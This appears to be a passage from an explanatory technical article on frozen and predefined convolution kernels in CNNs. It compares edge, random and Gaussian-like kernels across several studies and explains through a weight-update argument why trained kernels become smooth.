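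Concentrating a kernel's weight near its centre may matter more than making the kernel smooth. Cazenavette and colleagues smoothed the frozen random 8×8 kernels of a ConvMixer without moving their weight towards the centre. The network became more resistant to adversarial attacks, but its accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same. If smoothness were the main advantage of Trockman's kernels, that accuracy should have risen.

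Trockman and colleagues also report that their formula works poorly for 3×3 kernels, which are too small for much difference between centre and edge. The choice of frozen kernels thus seems to matter most at larger sizes, where energy explained is also most informative.

### Sixteen edge kernels against sixteen random ones

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, rebuilding ResNet-18 with 16 fixed 3×3 edge kernels in different orientations. After the first layer, each channel passes through one of these kernels, then normalisation and rectification, and only the pointwise layers learn. The resulting network, PFNet18, has 1.46 million parameters, compared with 11.23 million for ResNet-18.

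PFNet18 was more accurate than ResNet-18 on three of six small image datasets and less accurate on the other three. The differences ranged from +8.4 points on everyday objects to −5.5 on birds. Linse and colleagues also tested random kernels in place of the edge kernels on the flower dataset from the ConvNeXt experiments. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Network | Accuracy on flowers |
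|---|---|
| PFNet18, edge kernels, frozen | 80.7% ± 0.4 |
| PFNet18, kernels learned from an edge start | 80.1% ± 0.6 |
| PFNet18, random kernels, frozen | 74.0% ± 1.2 |
| PFNet18, kernels learned from a random start | 74.5% ± 0.9 |
| PFNet18, edge kernels, frozen, no blur in skip connections | 72.4% ± 0.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.4% ± 0.3 |

The edge kernels lead by almost seven points. A difference in span can't easily explain this, since the edge kernels span only eight of the nine dimensions, all but the constant kernel, while 16 random kernels span all nine. The individual shapes matter because each kernel acts on its own channel and rectification follows. Training the random kernels barely helped, which again suggests that 2,040 pictures are too few to learn good kernels.

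Some of PFNet18's skip connections keep only every second pixel in each direction, which can lose thin lines. Blurring the maps first with a 3×3 Gaussian had an even larger effect, raising accuracy by 8.3 points. Edge kernels alone were thus no better than ResNet-18 here, which fits the earlier evidence that a basis of derivatives also needs the Gaussian itself.

Edge kernels did better than random ones in the flower experiment, but it used only one small dataset, and Linse and colleagues did not train on ImageNet. The experiment also did not compare edge kernels with wavelets or with centred random kernels like Trockman's. A fair comparison would put equal numbers of each kind into the same network, assign them to channels at random and train every version from scratch.

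Fixed kernels can also be used in models of the brain. In *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) describe a network that learns only how to combine fixed wavelets. They report that it rivals a conventional pretrained network in predicting how the human visual cortex responds to natural scenes.

A random control would be especially important here. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, an untrained network matched responses in two early areas of human visual cortex, V1 and V2, better than a normally trained network did. It still did better after controlling for similarities between the images' raw pixels. Matching the trained network in early visual areas is therefore not a demanding test, and the wavelets may not be the reason for the match.

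### Why trained kernels become smooth

Experiments with frozen random kernels cannot explain why ordinary training produces smooth ones, but the rule for updating the weights suggests a reason. If $\delta_j$ is the derivative of the network's error $\ell$ with respect to output map $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{ji}(a,b)}=\sum_{m,n}\delta_j(m,n)\,x_i(m+a,\,n+b)$$

Each update is a weighted sum of patches of the input map. Neighbouring weights use the same map shifted by one pixel, so if the map is smooth, they change by similar amounts. The argument doesn't depend on what the labels mean, which would explain why Guth and Ménard found nearly the same patterns with random labels.

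The same process operates in a network with frozen random filters. Write $R_r$ for the frozen random filters, $W_j$ for the weighted sum of them that produces output $j$, and $G_j$ for the derivative of the error with respect to $W_j$. A free filter would change in proportion to $-G_j$. Training the mixing weights instead changes the combined filter by

$$\Delta W_j\propto-\sum_{r}\langle R_r,G_j\rangle\,R_r$$

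where the angle brackets stand for the sum of products of corresponding weights. With many random filters, this is nearly proportional to $-G_j$, so the combined filter moves almost as a free one would. Gavrikov and Keuper show an example from the first layer of their small ResNet. As $E$ increases, one combined filter changes from noise to a square green blob and then to a Gaussian-like spot. A network with enough frozen random filters therefore ends up applying smooth filters after all.

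This partly answers the objection. Random kernels work best where the network can rebuild ordinary filters from them, and they do worse with few channels or large kernels. But centred random kernels come within two points of learned ones in ConvNeXt Tiny, so high accuracy with a frozen basis is weak evidence for that particular basis. Gaussian derivatives are one of several families with suitable width and position.

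Smooth kernels are not necessarily Gaussian derivatives either. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) examines networks trained without labels to give similar outputs for shifted versions of the same image. On ImageNet photographs, almost all of the 256 learned kernels were sinusoids, and the rest were mostly noise. Sinusoids also appeared after training on portraits, whose statistics vary strongly with position.
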